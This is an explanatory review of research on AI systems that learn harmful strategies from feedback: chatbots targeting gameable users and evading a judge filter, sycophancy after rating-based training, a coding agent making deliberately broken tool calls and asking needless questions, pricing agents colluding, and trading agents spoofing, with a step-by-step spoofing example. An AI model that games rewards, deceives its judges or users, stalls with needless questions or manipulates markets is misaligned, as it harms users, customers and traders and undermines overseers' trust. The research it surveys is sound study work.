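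A chatbot can learn to target users by cues other than gullibility, so a developer who tests gullible users separately could miss the behavior. In one experiment, half the users were gameable, and their profiles differed from the others' only in saying that they liked red instead of blue. The chatbot learned to target them slightly faster than when the profiles called them gullible. In another experiment, the profiles and opening messages gave no clue, so the chatbot had to tell users apart by how they talked. It gave harmful replies in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others, so users who would never have rewarded such replies can get them by mistake.

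The researchers also had a chatbot write out its reasoning after training with a population in which 10% of users were gameable. It almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. One man had been off methamphetamine for three days. The chatbot advised him to take some to get through his shifts when his profile described him as dependent on the chatbot, but tried to help him stay off the drug when the profile described him as open to other ways of managing stress.

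### Fixes that hid the problem

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety examples into the training. Even when these made up three quarters of the data, they did little to stop the harm in the therapy task. But they improved the chatbot's benchmark scores, so a developer who relied on those scores would have thought the fix had worked.

The second fix used GPT-4o-mini as a judge to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but no version of it worked well in every task. In therapy talk, the judge removed most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned harmful behavior from the borderline ones that remained. In the booking task, the chatbot stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and instead discouraged people from traveling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The judge often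 missed this tactic, even though it could see the failed booking and, under its instructions, hiding an error counted as deception. The filter had removed the most obvious way to get a good rating without improving the ratings for honest replies.

The simulation rewarded these strategies unusually well, because the booking tool always failed and users who took the bad advice always had a good experience at first. Williams and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that their result requires only a small minority of real users to rate such behavior highly. That seems plausible, but it leaves open how often a deployed chatbot would find and exploit those users.

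### Competing for customers, voters and readers

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) used an audience instead of individual users. Two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign speeches from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, picked the one they preferred. El and Zou trained the model on the majority's choice. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. El and Zou instructed the models to stay faithful to the source.

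El and Zou then compared each trained model with its original version. Equal models would each win 50% of the contests. With text feedback, the results were:

| Task and model | Contests won | Problem measured | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
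| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Populist language in the speeches rose by two to three percentage points. The share of social media posts that encouraged unsafe or illegal acts also rose, from 1.6% to 1.9% for Qwen and from 1.0% to 1.4% for Llama.

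The paper's abstract makes the tradeoff sound larger. Its "188.6% more disinformation" refers to Qwen's results on social media, where disinformation rose from about 17 to 49 posts in 1,024. For sales, the abstract pairs a 6.3% gain with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the figures come from different training methods. The method that gained 6.3 points raised misrepresentation by 5.7%. The 14.0% rise amounts to about three extra pitches per thousand, less than the variation between repeated checks of the original model's pitches. The abstract's election figures also combine results from different models.

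The measures are crude as well. The test for disinformation flagged any number that wasn't in the source, whether or not it misled anyone. One flagged post said a bombing had killed 80 people when the article said at least 78. The audience included film characters, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. When El and Zou replaced these characters with plain demographic profiles, the models' gains were as large or larger on average. Misrepresentation and populism still rose, but election disinformation didn't rise on average, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly.

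The evidence that competition makes models less truthful is mixed. Qwen's social media posts are the clearest evidence that it does, but Llama became more popular with readers while adding fewer unsupported numbers. The experiment also doesn't show that the misleading statements were why models won the contests.

The simulated shoppers predicted real preferences well in the one case El and Zou checked. Thirty-eight people compared pitches from the original and trained Llama models and chose the trained model's 520 times out of 925, or 56.2%. But they only said which description would make them more likely to buy. Neither the simulation nor the survey accounts for customers who might return a watch case or leave a bad review because it is made of the wrong material.

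*Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a language model, AdLlama, to write ads that get more clicks. The training used a reward model built from click data on past ads that differed only in their text. In a ten-week test with 34,849 advertisers, the click rate was about 3.3% with AdLlama and 3.1% with a model trained to imitate good ads. This shows that training on an audience's reactions works outside a simulation. The reward and the main results are based on clicks, so they don't show whether the ads became less accurate. Advertisers chose which versions to run and could reject false claims, but they also profit from clicks.

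### Chatbots trained on real reactions

Companion chatbots were among the early systems trained this way. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023) describes a system from the company Chai Research that drafted several replies and used a reward model to choose one. The training data came from 50 million partial conversations, each labeled with how many more messages the user sent. Williams and colleagues point out that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm happened on platforms known to optimize user feedback, including Chai's. These cases are consistent with their results but can't show that the training was the cause.

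There is better evidence from Meta's general chatbot, whose users can mark a reply with a heart. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict these hearts and combined it with rewards for helpfulness and safety. They then tested three versions on real users, with at least a million messages each:

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
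|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so the chatbot learned to say goodbye, sometimes right after the user said hello. These goodbyes exploit a pattern in the ratings and hardly manipulate anyone. The shift to more cheerful replies is closer to the simulated results. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The reward model was also poor at distinguishing true replies from false ones and tended to score justified refusals low. Hearts remained rare even in the most strongly trained version, at about 1.3 per thousand replies.

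A similar problem reached the public on April 25, 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this probably weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy. The update also included several other changes, so the ratings may not have been the only cause.

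The failure of OpenAI's tests closely matches what happened in the simulations. Its standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial liked the new model. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the evaluation and trial results. None of the tests it ran before release measured sycophancy.

Sycophancy also has sources other than ratings. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) examined 13 versions of open models at different stages of training. Even models trained only to predict text deferred to claims in the user's message. Dropping a correct answer because the user objected was largely absent at that stage but present in every model with later training. That training includes imitating good answers as well as learning from preferences, so the pattern alone doesn't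 show that ratings are the cause.

Real users can also expose a bad strategy that a model has learned. The company Cursor retrains its coding agent, Composer, on users' reactions as often as every five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports that the agent learned to make deliberately broken tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because Cursor discarded those examples instead of penalizing them. It also learned to ask needless questions to avoid making risky edits. Cursor noticed both problems and corrected the reward. Programmers can see whether their code works, so they are harder to fool than someone who wants reassurance about a relationship.

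*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied the kinds of conversation where users' ratings are less reliable. It used an automated classifier to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for those that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Fewer than one in a thousand had a severe risk of distorting beliefs. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of these distortions got more thumbs-up than average. Some users later regretted sending messages Claude had drafted. But most users who had acted on false beliefs that Claude had validated still held them, so they would have had no reason to give a thumbs-down.

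That study measured what users reward but didn't test what a model learns from those rewards. About 0.3% of conversations showed signs of severe vulnerability, compared with 2% in the therapy experiment, and a vulnerable person doesn't necessarily reward harmful replies. Evidence from deployed chatbots supports the simulated findings that training on reactions can make a model more flattering and that ordinary tests can miss this, but it doesn't show a chatbot learning to single out susceptible users. To look for that, a company would have to compare how its model treats different kinds of users before and after training on their ratings.

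After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give long-term satisfaction much more weight. Han and colleagues likewise suggest training on trust or on whether users come back. A longer-term measure would penalize flattery that people come to regret, but it would also reward a chatbot for making people depend on it, just as a recommender with a longer horizon can gain by changing its users' tastes.

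## Pricing agents that keep prices above the competitive level

The human behavior in a pricing program's task is demand, meaning how many people buy at each price. The program doesn't need to persuade or deceive anyone, because customers see the price and decide whether to pay it. Competition protects customers, since a seller who charges too much loses them to a cheaper one. But if every seller uses a program, the programs may learn not to undercut each other.

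*Tacit collusion* means that competitors keep prices high without any agreement, because each expects the others to punish a price cut. Prices can also be high for other reasons, such as sellers misjudging their market, and much of the recent research is about telling these cases apart. Most of it uses a game from *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020).

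### Two sellers and a threat

Two firms sell similar products that cost 1 each to make. In every period they set their prices at the same moment, and afterwards each sees what the other charged. Firm i's share of all possible customers is

q_i = e^((2 − p_i)/0.25) / (e^((2 − p_1)/0.25) + e^((2 − p_2)/0.25) + 1)

where p_1 and p_2 are the prices and the final 1 accounts for people who buy nothing. The firm's profit is (p_i − 1)·q_i. A higher price earns more per sale but drives some customers to the other firm and others out of the market.

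Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, works out the two benchmark prices. If the other firm's price stays fixed, a firm's profit is highest when

p_i = 1 + 0.25/(1 − q_i)

When both firms satisfy this condition, they are in a Nash equilibrium, with a price of about 1.47. A monopolist that owned both products would gain nothing by moving a customer from one to the other, so its condition has 2q in place of q_i, which gives a price of about 1.92. Putting these prices into the profit formula gives the first two rows below. The third row shows the best firm 1 can do for one period if firm 2 still charges the monopoly price.

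| Situation | Firm 1's price | Firm 2's price | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 1.47 | 1.47 | 0.223 | 0.223 |
| Joint monopoly | 1.92 | 1.92 | 0.337 | 0.337 |
| Firm 1 undercuts | 1.66 | 1.92 | 0.412 | 0.201 |

In a single period, undercutting pays. Now suppose that firm 2 answers any undercut by charging the Nash price forever, and that firm 1 discounts future profits by a factor of γ per period. Keeping the monopoly price is then worth 0.3375/(1 − γ). Undercutting is worth 0.4117 now plus 0.2229·γ/(1 − γ) later. Keeping the price is at least as good when

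γ ≥ (0.4117 − 0.3375)/(0.4117 − 0.2229) ≈ 0.39

A firm that cares even moderately about the future should therefore leave the high price alone, as long as it believes the threat.

At the monopoly price, 27% of customers buy nothing, compared with 6% at the Nash price. Consumer surplus, the value buyers get from their purchases beyond what they pay, falls by 0.39 per period, while the two firms together gain only 0.23.

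### How Q-learners came to punish undercutting

Calvano and colleagues had two Q-learning programs play this game. Each could choose from 15 prices and remembered only the previous period's pair of prices, so it faced 225 possible situations and kept 3,375 estimates, one for each price in each situation. After every period it updated one of them:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)·Q(s, a) + α·(profit + γ·max Q(s′, a′))

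Here, s is the situation, a is the price the program chose, and s′ is the situation that followed. In the main experiment, α was 0.15 and γ was 0.95. At first, the programs picked prices at random, but they did so less and less often.

Under the update rule, the programs can learn to punish price cuts without anyone programming them to do so. Suppose program A undercuts program B. If A keeps its price low, B earns only about 0.20 by holding the monopoly price, so B's estimates come to favor cutting its own price in that situation. A's estimate for undercutting includes the value of the situation that follows, which drops once B has learned to respond. Punishment can sustain high prices in this way, but no theorem guarantees that two such learners will reach that outcome.

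The pricing programs nearly always kept prices above the competitive level. With two sellers, they captured on average 85% of the difference between Nash and monopoly profits. The figure was 64% with three sellers and 56% with four.

To find out why prices stayed above the competitive level, Calvano and colleagues took control of one trained program for a single period and made it undercut its rival. The rival responded by cutting its own price, and both prices usually climbed back over the next five to seven periods. For example, when both programs had been charging 1.78, the rival dropped its price to about 1.54 whether the forced cut was large or small. In more than 95% of cases, the program that undercut ended up worse off. The programs never learned to respond to a cut with permanently low prices, probably because one of them would sooner or later have tried a low price at random and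 left both stuck there.

The high prices also mostly disappeared when punishment couldn't work. Programs with no memory of past prices earned little more than the Nash profit, and at γ = 0.35 the gain was 16%. This is strong evidence that the programs were colluding rather than pricing high because they had learned badly. Schildknecht (2026), in *Tacit Algorithmic Collusion*, rewrote the experiment in another programming language and got the same results.

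The main weakness of these agents is that they learn slowly. A typical run took 850,000 periods to settle, which is 97 years if prices change once an hour. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) used a more modern learner that also updates its estimates for nearby prices, which cut the time to about 50,000 periods, or six years. But punishment made cheating unprofitable in only 36% of those simulations. By contrast, *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) found that PPO, a widely used modern form of reinforcement learning, moved toward the Nash price.

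### Language models told to maximize profit

A language model can start setting prices on its first day. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024; accepted at an economics and computing conference in 2026) put two copies of GPT-4 into the same game for 300 periods. Each copy received up to 100 periods of past prices and its own sales, along with notes it had written to itself. The instructions set long-run profit as the goal and did not mention colluding or retaliating. The copies could not send messages, unlike the models that fixed prices by email in Vending-Bench.

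One of the two versions of the instructions added that the model should not take actions that "undermine profitability", and the other added that charging less than a competitor usually sells more. Over 21 runs each, both led to prices above the Nash level, and the first brought profits close to those of a monopoly. Models given the first version could also state, when asked, that lower prices sell more, so the wording apparently changed what they focused on.

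Fish and colleagues also tried to show that concern about price wars affected the models' prices. They rewound the runs to early periods and replaced a model's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The model then charged 0.039 more on average, about 5% of the monopoly markup, so the effect was real but small. The models also rarely wrote about price wars, using "price war" or "pricing war" in 239 of some 88,000 sentences.

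The result is less uniform across models. When Garra repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, 76% of runs with the first version ended above the Nash price. With the second version, only 29% did, and the average price was below the Nash price.

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, asked whether high prices survive when the sellers differ. Their agents ran on a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Patient agents had instructions to use a discount factor of 0.95, and short-sighted ones a factor of 0. Each condition had ten runs:

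| Sellers | Average price | Above the two-seller Nash price | Above the Nash price for that many sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two patient | 1.80 | 22% | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 1.62 | 10% | 10% |
| Two patient, one unable to see its rival's prices | 1.58 | 7% | 7% |
| Three patient | 2.00 | 36% | 46% |
| Four patient | 1.63 | 11% | 23% |
| Five patient | 1.51 | 3% | 15% |

The competitive price falls as sellers join a market. The demand formula puts it at 1.47 for two sellers, 1.37 for three, 1.33 for four and 1.31 for five. Keppo and colleagues report the third column, which measures every market against the two-seller price, and conclude that adding sellers breaks up collusion. When each market is measured against its own competitive price, four sellers overcharge as much as two, and five still charge 15% too much, although the five sellers' prices hadn't settled after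 1,000 periods. Three sellers charged exactly the monopoly price for a market of three, which is 2.00, but they may have found it without much strategy because it is also a round number and twice the cost.

Keppo and colleagues also paired a language model with a trained Q-learner. Prices never settled and stayed 2% to 8% above the Nash level, apparently because the Q-learner didn't respond to the language model's attempts to keep prices steady. A large and a small DeepSeek model, by contrast, sustained prices 21% above the Nash level.

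Mixing models from different companies doesn't reliably help customers. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) ran markets of four sellers using the cheapest models from four vendors. All-Claude markets captured 79% of the possible gain over Nash profits, all-Gemini markets 72%, and all-DeepSeek markets 24%. All-GPT markets captured none of it, but their customers did no better because prices drifted above the monopoly level. On average, mixed markets were no less collusive than uniform ones. Adding Gemini, which opened at the highest price, tended to raise the other models' prices.

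How a company sets up its pricing agent may affect prices as much as the model it uses. Bichler and colleagues studied a harsher market, where the cheapest seller gets every customer. Agents that were given the full list of past prices and set a new price each period kept prices high. Agents that were given only a summary of their own profits and updated a range of prices every 25 periods drove prices down through competition. The second setup is also cheaper to run, so some sellers may choose it for reasons unrelated to competition law.

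### Forcing a price cut in a copy of the market

Most of these studies of language models measure prices and profits, which can't show whether an agent would punish a rival for cutting its price. Fish and colleagues found that a model's price tended to follow its rival's previous price, but two firms that each only adjusted to the market would show the same pattern.

Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, adapted the forced price cut to language models, whose answers vary from one call to the next. They copied a running market, including every agent's notes and the random numbers that would shape its answers, and made one agent in the copy cut its price by 10%. Apart from some technical noise, any later difference between the two markets came from that cut.

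Suppose both firms charge 1.81, and in a copy of the market one is forced to charge 1.63. If its rival then charges 1.63 in the copy but 1.81 in the original, the rival has matched the full cut, which counts as a response of 1. Even a firm that only maximizes its current profit matches between 0.29 and 0.44 of a cut, depending on the prices. Tran and Yu count a larger response as punishment if the cut also fails to raise the profit of the firm that made it. The test correctly identified punishment by Q-learners, which responded by 1.30, and by a language model instructed to retaliate.

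Of nine language-model setups without such orders, only GPT-5.2 punished price cuts. It matched cuts in full but reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions. Fish and colleagues report that their original findings hold for GPT-5.2, but they ran longer sessions, and eight sessions with such varied results are too few to settle the disagreement.

Many of the other high prices came from fixed rules. Tran and Yu multiplied all the money in the game by ten, as if changing the currency. This also raises the Nash and monopoly prices tenfold, so an agent that understands its market should set its price at the same relative position between them. In six of seven setups, that position changed. Qwen3-8B went from far above the monopoly price to almost exactly on it, so a researcher who had tested only the second currency might have reported perfect collusion.

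The models' responses were also a poor guide to their behavior. Several open-weight models mentioned price wars or retaliation in up to 16% of their responses but never retaliated.

Tran and Yu then trained a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, against different rivals and paired each result with a copy of itself:

| Rival during training | Price with a copy of itself | Share of a 10% cut that the copy follows |
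|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | about 7.40 | none |
| A copy of itself | 1.50 | none |
| One that repeats the model's last price | 2.00 | none |
| One that often undercuts | 2.00 | all of it |

The last two pairs charge the same price and earn the same profit, about 1.5 times the Nash level. In one pair, each model had learned to avoid price cuts because its training rival retaliated, but it never learned to retaliate itself, so a 10% cut is profitable. In the other, each model had learned to match price cuts because matching was profitable in training, so it also punishes a copy of itself that cuts its price. A seller could buy such an agent just to cope with an aggressive competitor and end up in a cartel if the competitor buys the same one.

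This cartel is fragile. The copies kept prices high and made a 10% cut unprofitable in only four of nine training runs. Small cuts are profitable even when the rival matches them, because the cartel's price of 2.00 is above the monopoly price. If both firms lower their price to 1.90, each earns 0.337 instead of 0.333.

None of the models discovered the better response to a cheater, which was to start a costly price war that would make the cheater stop. They tried one only 5 to 23 times in roughly 40,000 responses, and training can reinforce only what a model tries. Q-learners, which try every price, discovered this response in 49 of 50 runs, with 30 times as much experience. When Tran and Yu forced the models to wage occasional price wars during training, the models learned to wage them on their own, but mostly in situations similar to those in which they had been forced to.

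The trained models in the pricing tests had at most 4 billion parameters. GPT-5.2, the only commercial model tested, was also the only one that punished price cuts. Newer models may do so more often, though GPT-5.5 did not punish its rivals when Tran and Yu audited it in a trading market.

Keppo and colleagues argue, correctly, that high prices harm customers whatever the reasoning behind them. But the reasoning affects how long the prices last. If no seller punishes undercutting, the first seller to try it will find it profitable and keep doing it.

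### Gasoline stations and other real markets

The best-known field study, by Assad and colleagues, covers German gasoline stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. According to Frick's summary, average margins rose by almost a third when two nearby competitors both adopted the software, but didn't change significantly when only one did. The increase took about two years to appear, roughly as long as human sellers have taken to reach tacit collusion elsewhere.

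One would expect this if the programs were learning to accommodate each other. A station that had just found a better way to charge inattentive drivers should have gained on its own. But the researchers couldn't see which stations had bought software, so they inferred it from sudden changes in how the stations set prices. They also couldn't force a station to cut its price, so the study doesn't show that the software punished price cuts.

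Lee points to other evidence, including repricing patterns on Amazon that look like tacit collusion. Another study found that prices rise for all sellers when one of them can change its prices faster than the rest, so software can raise prices even if it never learns to collude. Fish and colleagues cite broader but less direct evidence from a 2026 study by Adams and colleagues, in which firms that adopted AI pricing had faster growth in markups. Those firms may differ from others in many ways, and a markup can also grow because costs fall.

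None of this evidence comes from sellers known to use language models. Delta has said that generative AI sets some of its domestic fares, but such deployments are too recent to have produced much public data.

### High prices without an agreement

A seller may generally charge as much as it likes, but competition law forbids agreeing on prices with competitors. Investigators look for evidence of an agreement, such as messages and meetings. Two Q-learning programs that punish each other's price cuts leave no such evidence. Their owners may never have been in contact, and may not know what the programs have learned.

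Language models at least have written instructions that an investigator could read. But the instructions that led to near-monopoly profits in Fish and colleagues' experiments contained nothing a court would object to, and a ban on telling software to protect profits would cover most businesses. Blaming whichever seller raised its price first could also miss the sellers that benefited most. In Lee's mixed markets, Gemini pushed prices up, and Claude and DeepSeek then charged a few cents less and earned more than Gemini.

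Governments have found it easier to act when competitors share software. In August 2024 the US Department of Justice sued RealPage, which recommends rents to landlords, over its use of private data from competing landlords. In November 2025 the department proposed a settlement under which RealPage would stop using competitors' private data when it recommends a rent, and would train its models only on private data at least a year old. Keppo and colleagues say their result on unequal data supports the theory behind the case. It does so only loosely, because their agents lost access to a rival's ordinary past prices, which anyone can look up in many markets.

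Two states have also passed laws. New York's law, in force since December 2025, bars landlords from setting rents with software that coordinates between them. California's took effect in January 2026 and covers every industry. It prohibits using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and coercing others to adopt the algorithm's recommended prices. Sellers whose separate programs had learned to punish each other would probably not break the California law, since it requires an agreement or coercion.

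Another approach is to change what the agents experience. Garra tested three remedies on DeepSeek-V3.1, using the instructions that had led to higher prices. The average price was 1.73 without a remedy. A warning that regulators were watching lowered it to 1.58. A hidden penalty that grew with the overcharge lowered it to 1.51, close to the Nash price. Adding a third seller that picked prices at random around the old competitive level lowered it to 1.33, below the Nash price for the three-seller market. The ranking is tentative because each remedy was tested in seven runs.

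The evidence is mixed on whether telling agents not to collude works. In *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), pairs of models chose how much to produce instead of what to charge. A written ban had no reliable effect, while a system that detected coordination and imposed penalties cut severe collusion from 50% of runs to 5.6%. Keppo and colleagues found that an instruction to avoid collusion lowered the price set by two patient GPT-5-mini agents from 2.31 to 1.04, barely above cost. Sellers have little reason to add an instruction that removes nearly all their profit.

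Penalties don't depend on the seller's cooperation, but Garra's regulator could calculate them only because it knew the demand formula and therefore the competitive price. A real regulator would have to estimate that price from a market where the programs may already have raised prices.

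## Trading agents that mislead other traders

Share traders don't know what a share is worth, so they estimate it, partly from what other people are offering. A trading program can therefore profit by changing those estimates.

### One spoof, step by step

An exchange keeps a *limit order book* for each share, which lists the offers to buy and sell that nobody has accepted yet. A *limit order* names a number of shares and the worst price its sender will take, while a *market order* trades immediately at the best price on the list. Wang, Hoang and colleagues (2021), in *Spoofing the Limit Order Book*, give an example that, without its one suspicious order, looks like this:

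| Offers to buy | Offers to sell |
|---|---|
| 3 shares at 101.01 | 8 shares at 101.03 |
| 11 shares at 100.99 | 20 shares at 101.04 |
| 18 shares at 100.98 | 15 shares at 101.10 |
| | 4 shares at 101.12 |

Many traders treat a surplus of buyers as a sign that the price is about to rise. A common measure is the imbalance,

(V_b − V_a) / (V_b + V_a)

where V_b is the number of shares that people are offering to buy and V_a the number they are offering to sell. It runs from −1 to 1. The signal is usually worth reading. In Nasdaq data from April 2023, Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas, in *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, found that market orders to buy Apple shares arrived almost nine times as often when the best prices leaned toward buyers as when they leaned toward sellers.

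*Spoofing* exploits this. Suppose the share is worth 101.02 and a trader has ten to sell:

1. The trader places a real order to sell 10 shares at 101.06.
2. The trader also places an order to buy 200 shares at 101.00, intending to cancel it. The imbalance across the whole book jumps from −0.28 to 0.61.
3. Other traders raise their estimates to 101.08 and buy everything on offer below that price, including the 10 shares at 101.06.
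4. The trader cancels the order for 200 shares, and the estimates fall back to 101.02.

The spoofer has sold the shares for 4 cents each more than they are worth, and the buyers have lost the same amount. That is only 40 cents, but a program can repeat the trick all day. In one alleged case that Wang and colleagues reproduce from a British regulator's notice, the whole sequence took 0.6 seconds. The spoofer's main risk is that somebody fills the order for 200 shares before the spoofer cancels it. That order is priced just below the best offer to buy, so a seller would first have to sell 3 shares at 101.01.

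Nobody would pay 101.06 for a share they knew to be worth 101.02, so the agent's whole profit depends on the buyer's false belief. The agent deceives other traders without talking to them. Many of these traders are also programs, but they trade with people's money.

Traders could protect themselves from spoofing by ignoring the order book, but they would lose useful information. Wang and colleagues simulated a market with some traders who ignored the book and others who used recent orders to estimate which prices the market would accept. Without a spoofer, using the book was profitable, brought prices closer to the share's value, and raised the total gains from trade. A simple spoofer could push the price up and reduce those gains. When the traders could change strategy in response, fewer used the book, but some still did, so the market remained vulnerable to spoofing.

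Wang and colleagues suggest that exchanges hide the best few prices on each side. If an exchange hid the best two, nobody would see the order for 200 shares in the example. A spoofer could probe for the hidden prices, but in the simulations the effort and risk outweighed the gain. Hiding prices also removes information about honest traders' orders, so it helps only in some markets.

### Programs with profit as their only goal

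Human spoofers mislead other traders deliberately, but researchers have also asked whether a program would learn to spoof if its developer asked only for profit. *Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) presented an early model in which spoofing was one of the agent's predefined actions. The model could therefore show when spoofing is profitable, but not whether an agent would learn it without being given it as an option.

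*Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?* (Mizuta, 2020) used a genetic algorithm to search for profitable trades. The algorithm keeps the best candidates in each generation, then mixes and randomly alters them to make new ones. Each candidate program was a list of 800 actions (buy one share, sell one share or do nothing), scored by its profit in a simulated market with 900 other traders. After 15 million simulations, the best program bought heavily at the start, which raised the price. Traders who followed trends then kept buying, and the program sold them its shares at the higher price.

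The profit came from traders who mistook the program's own buying for a trend, though this isn't spoofing, because every order was real. Those traders were part of Mizuta's simulation, and his settings let them give far more weight to trends than to the share's value. They also made the same choices in every simulation unless the program's trades changed something, so the algorithm could memorize one market. Mizuta ran the full experiment once, so it shows that such a strategy can emerge but not how easily.

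Mizuta's comparison run may matter more in practice. Developers usually test trading programs by *backtesting*, where the programs trade against recorded prices that don't respond to their orders. Under those conditions, the algorithm did not discover manipulation as a strategy and bought when the share was cheap.

*Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo, 2026) replaces the other traders with a formula in which large orders move the price only slightly more than small ones. An order for v shares moves it by θ·v^0.1, where θ is a constant. Ten purchases of one share therefore raise the price by 10θ, while a single sale of ten shares lowers it by only 1.26θ. The trading program had to finish with no shares, so it could profit only through its own effect on the price. Without access to the formula, it found profitable strategies when random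 price movements were moderate, but none when they were large enough to hide its effect.

Cartea and colleagues model a real market most closely, because they estimated other traders' reactions from the Nasdaq data. Their program is a *market maker*, which offers to buy and to sell and earns the difference between the two prices. Its reward is its change in wealth minus αq², where q is the number of shares it holds and α sets the penalty for holding them. At each step, it can place a small order, place a large order that it cancels before the next step, trade immediately, or do nothing. Spoofing requires a sequence of these actions, such as a large order to buy followed by an order to sell.

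Cartea and colleagues' figures for Cisco show why placing a fake buy order before selling can help. An offer to sell at the best price had a 1.5% chance of finding a buyer within a second in a balanced book, and a 3.8% chance in a book that leaned toward buyers. Two honest one-second attempts therefore succeed 3.0% of the time, while spending the first second on a fake buy order and the next on selling succeeds 3.8% of the time. For Apple, the same calculation gives 24% for honest selling and 19% for spoofing. But the full model also includes the chance that somebody fills the large fake order and the program quickly resells the shares at a profit. For every stock they tested, Cartea and colleagues found values of α at which the best policy includes spoofing. That policy spoofs more when the penalty for holding shares is low and less when the gap between buying and selling prices is narrow.

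This result applies to any learning algorithm good enough to find the best policy. However, the model gives the agent an action that places a large order and always cancels it, which is already much of what spoofing involves. The main version of the model also assumes that a large order always tilts the order book, though the conclusion still holds if a large order only makes a tilt much more likely.

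A program may also manipulate a price to profit from something it owns elsewhere. A *financial benchmark* is a published price or rate that other contracts use to determine payments. If a trader holds a contract that pays $10,000 for every cent the benchmark rises, it can lose $4,000 on trades that raise the benchmark by a cent and still come out $6,000 ahead. *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (Shearer and Rauterberg, 2022) simulated a trader in this position, using deep reinforcement learning for some of its strategies. The trader earned less from trading but gained much more from the benchmark, at the expense of anyone with the opposite contract. The other traders followed simple rules and had no stake in the benchmark. The experimenters created the motive to manipulate by giving the program its outside holdings.

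*The Agentic Regulator* (2025), which proposes a governance framework for AI in finance, concludes from simulation studies that spoofing often arises among trading agents. This finding comes from markets that researchers built to study spoofing, all of which contained something to exploit.

### Teaching a program not to spoof

*Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2022) studied the problem and tested a remedy. Its simulated market had 1,000 traders that followed simple rules and ten fast traders that predicted prices from the order book. A Q-learning program could buy, sell, place a buy order slightly below the current price, cancel or renew that order, or do nothing. Its reward was its profit minus a small fee for each request to the exchange.

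A version that could only buy, sell or do nothing earned about $400 a day. With all the actions available, the program learned to spoof and earned between $24,000 and $121,000, depending on how large its waiting orders were. Byrd set the size of those orders and supplied the traders who reacted to them, but the reward favored spoofing only because it made more money.

Byrd then trained a neural network to recognize spoofing, using examples from a spoofer he had written by hand. It rates a trader's last 20 order actions with a number Θ between 0 and 1. One remedy uses the rating to reduce the reward for a profitable sale:

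r′ = r·(1 − Θ)

A $1,000 profit with a rating of 0.75 then counts as $250. The other remedy applies the same reduction to an action's estimated value just before the program chooses, using the rating that the program's recent history would have if it took that action.

The last column below adds up the average losses of the ten traders who read the book:

| Program | Average spoofing rating | Program's daily profit | Book readers' combined daily loss |
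|---|---|---|---|
| Honest rule written by hand | 0.000 | $517 | $13,000 |
| Spoofing rule written by hand | 0.842 | $48,627 | $1.4 million |
| Learner without a remedy | 0.755 | $61,764 | $7.0 million |
| Learner with reduced rewards | 0.072 | $19,987 | $786,000 |
| Learner with reduced action values | 0.043 | $21,871 | $768,000 |

Without a remedy, the program collected less than 1% of what the book readers lost. Nearly all the rest went to the ordinary traders, who ignored the book and happened to be on the other side of the trades. The harm from spoofing can therefore be far larger than the spoofer's profit.

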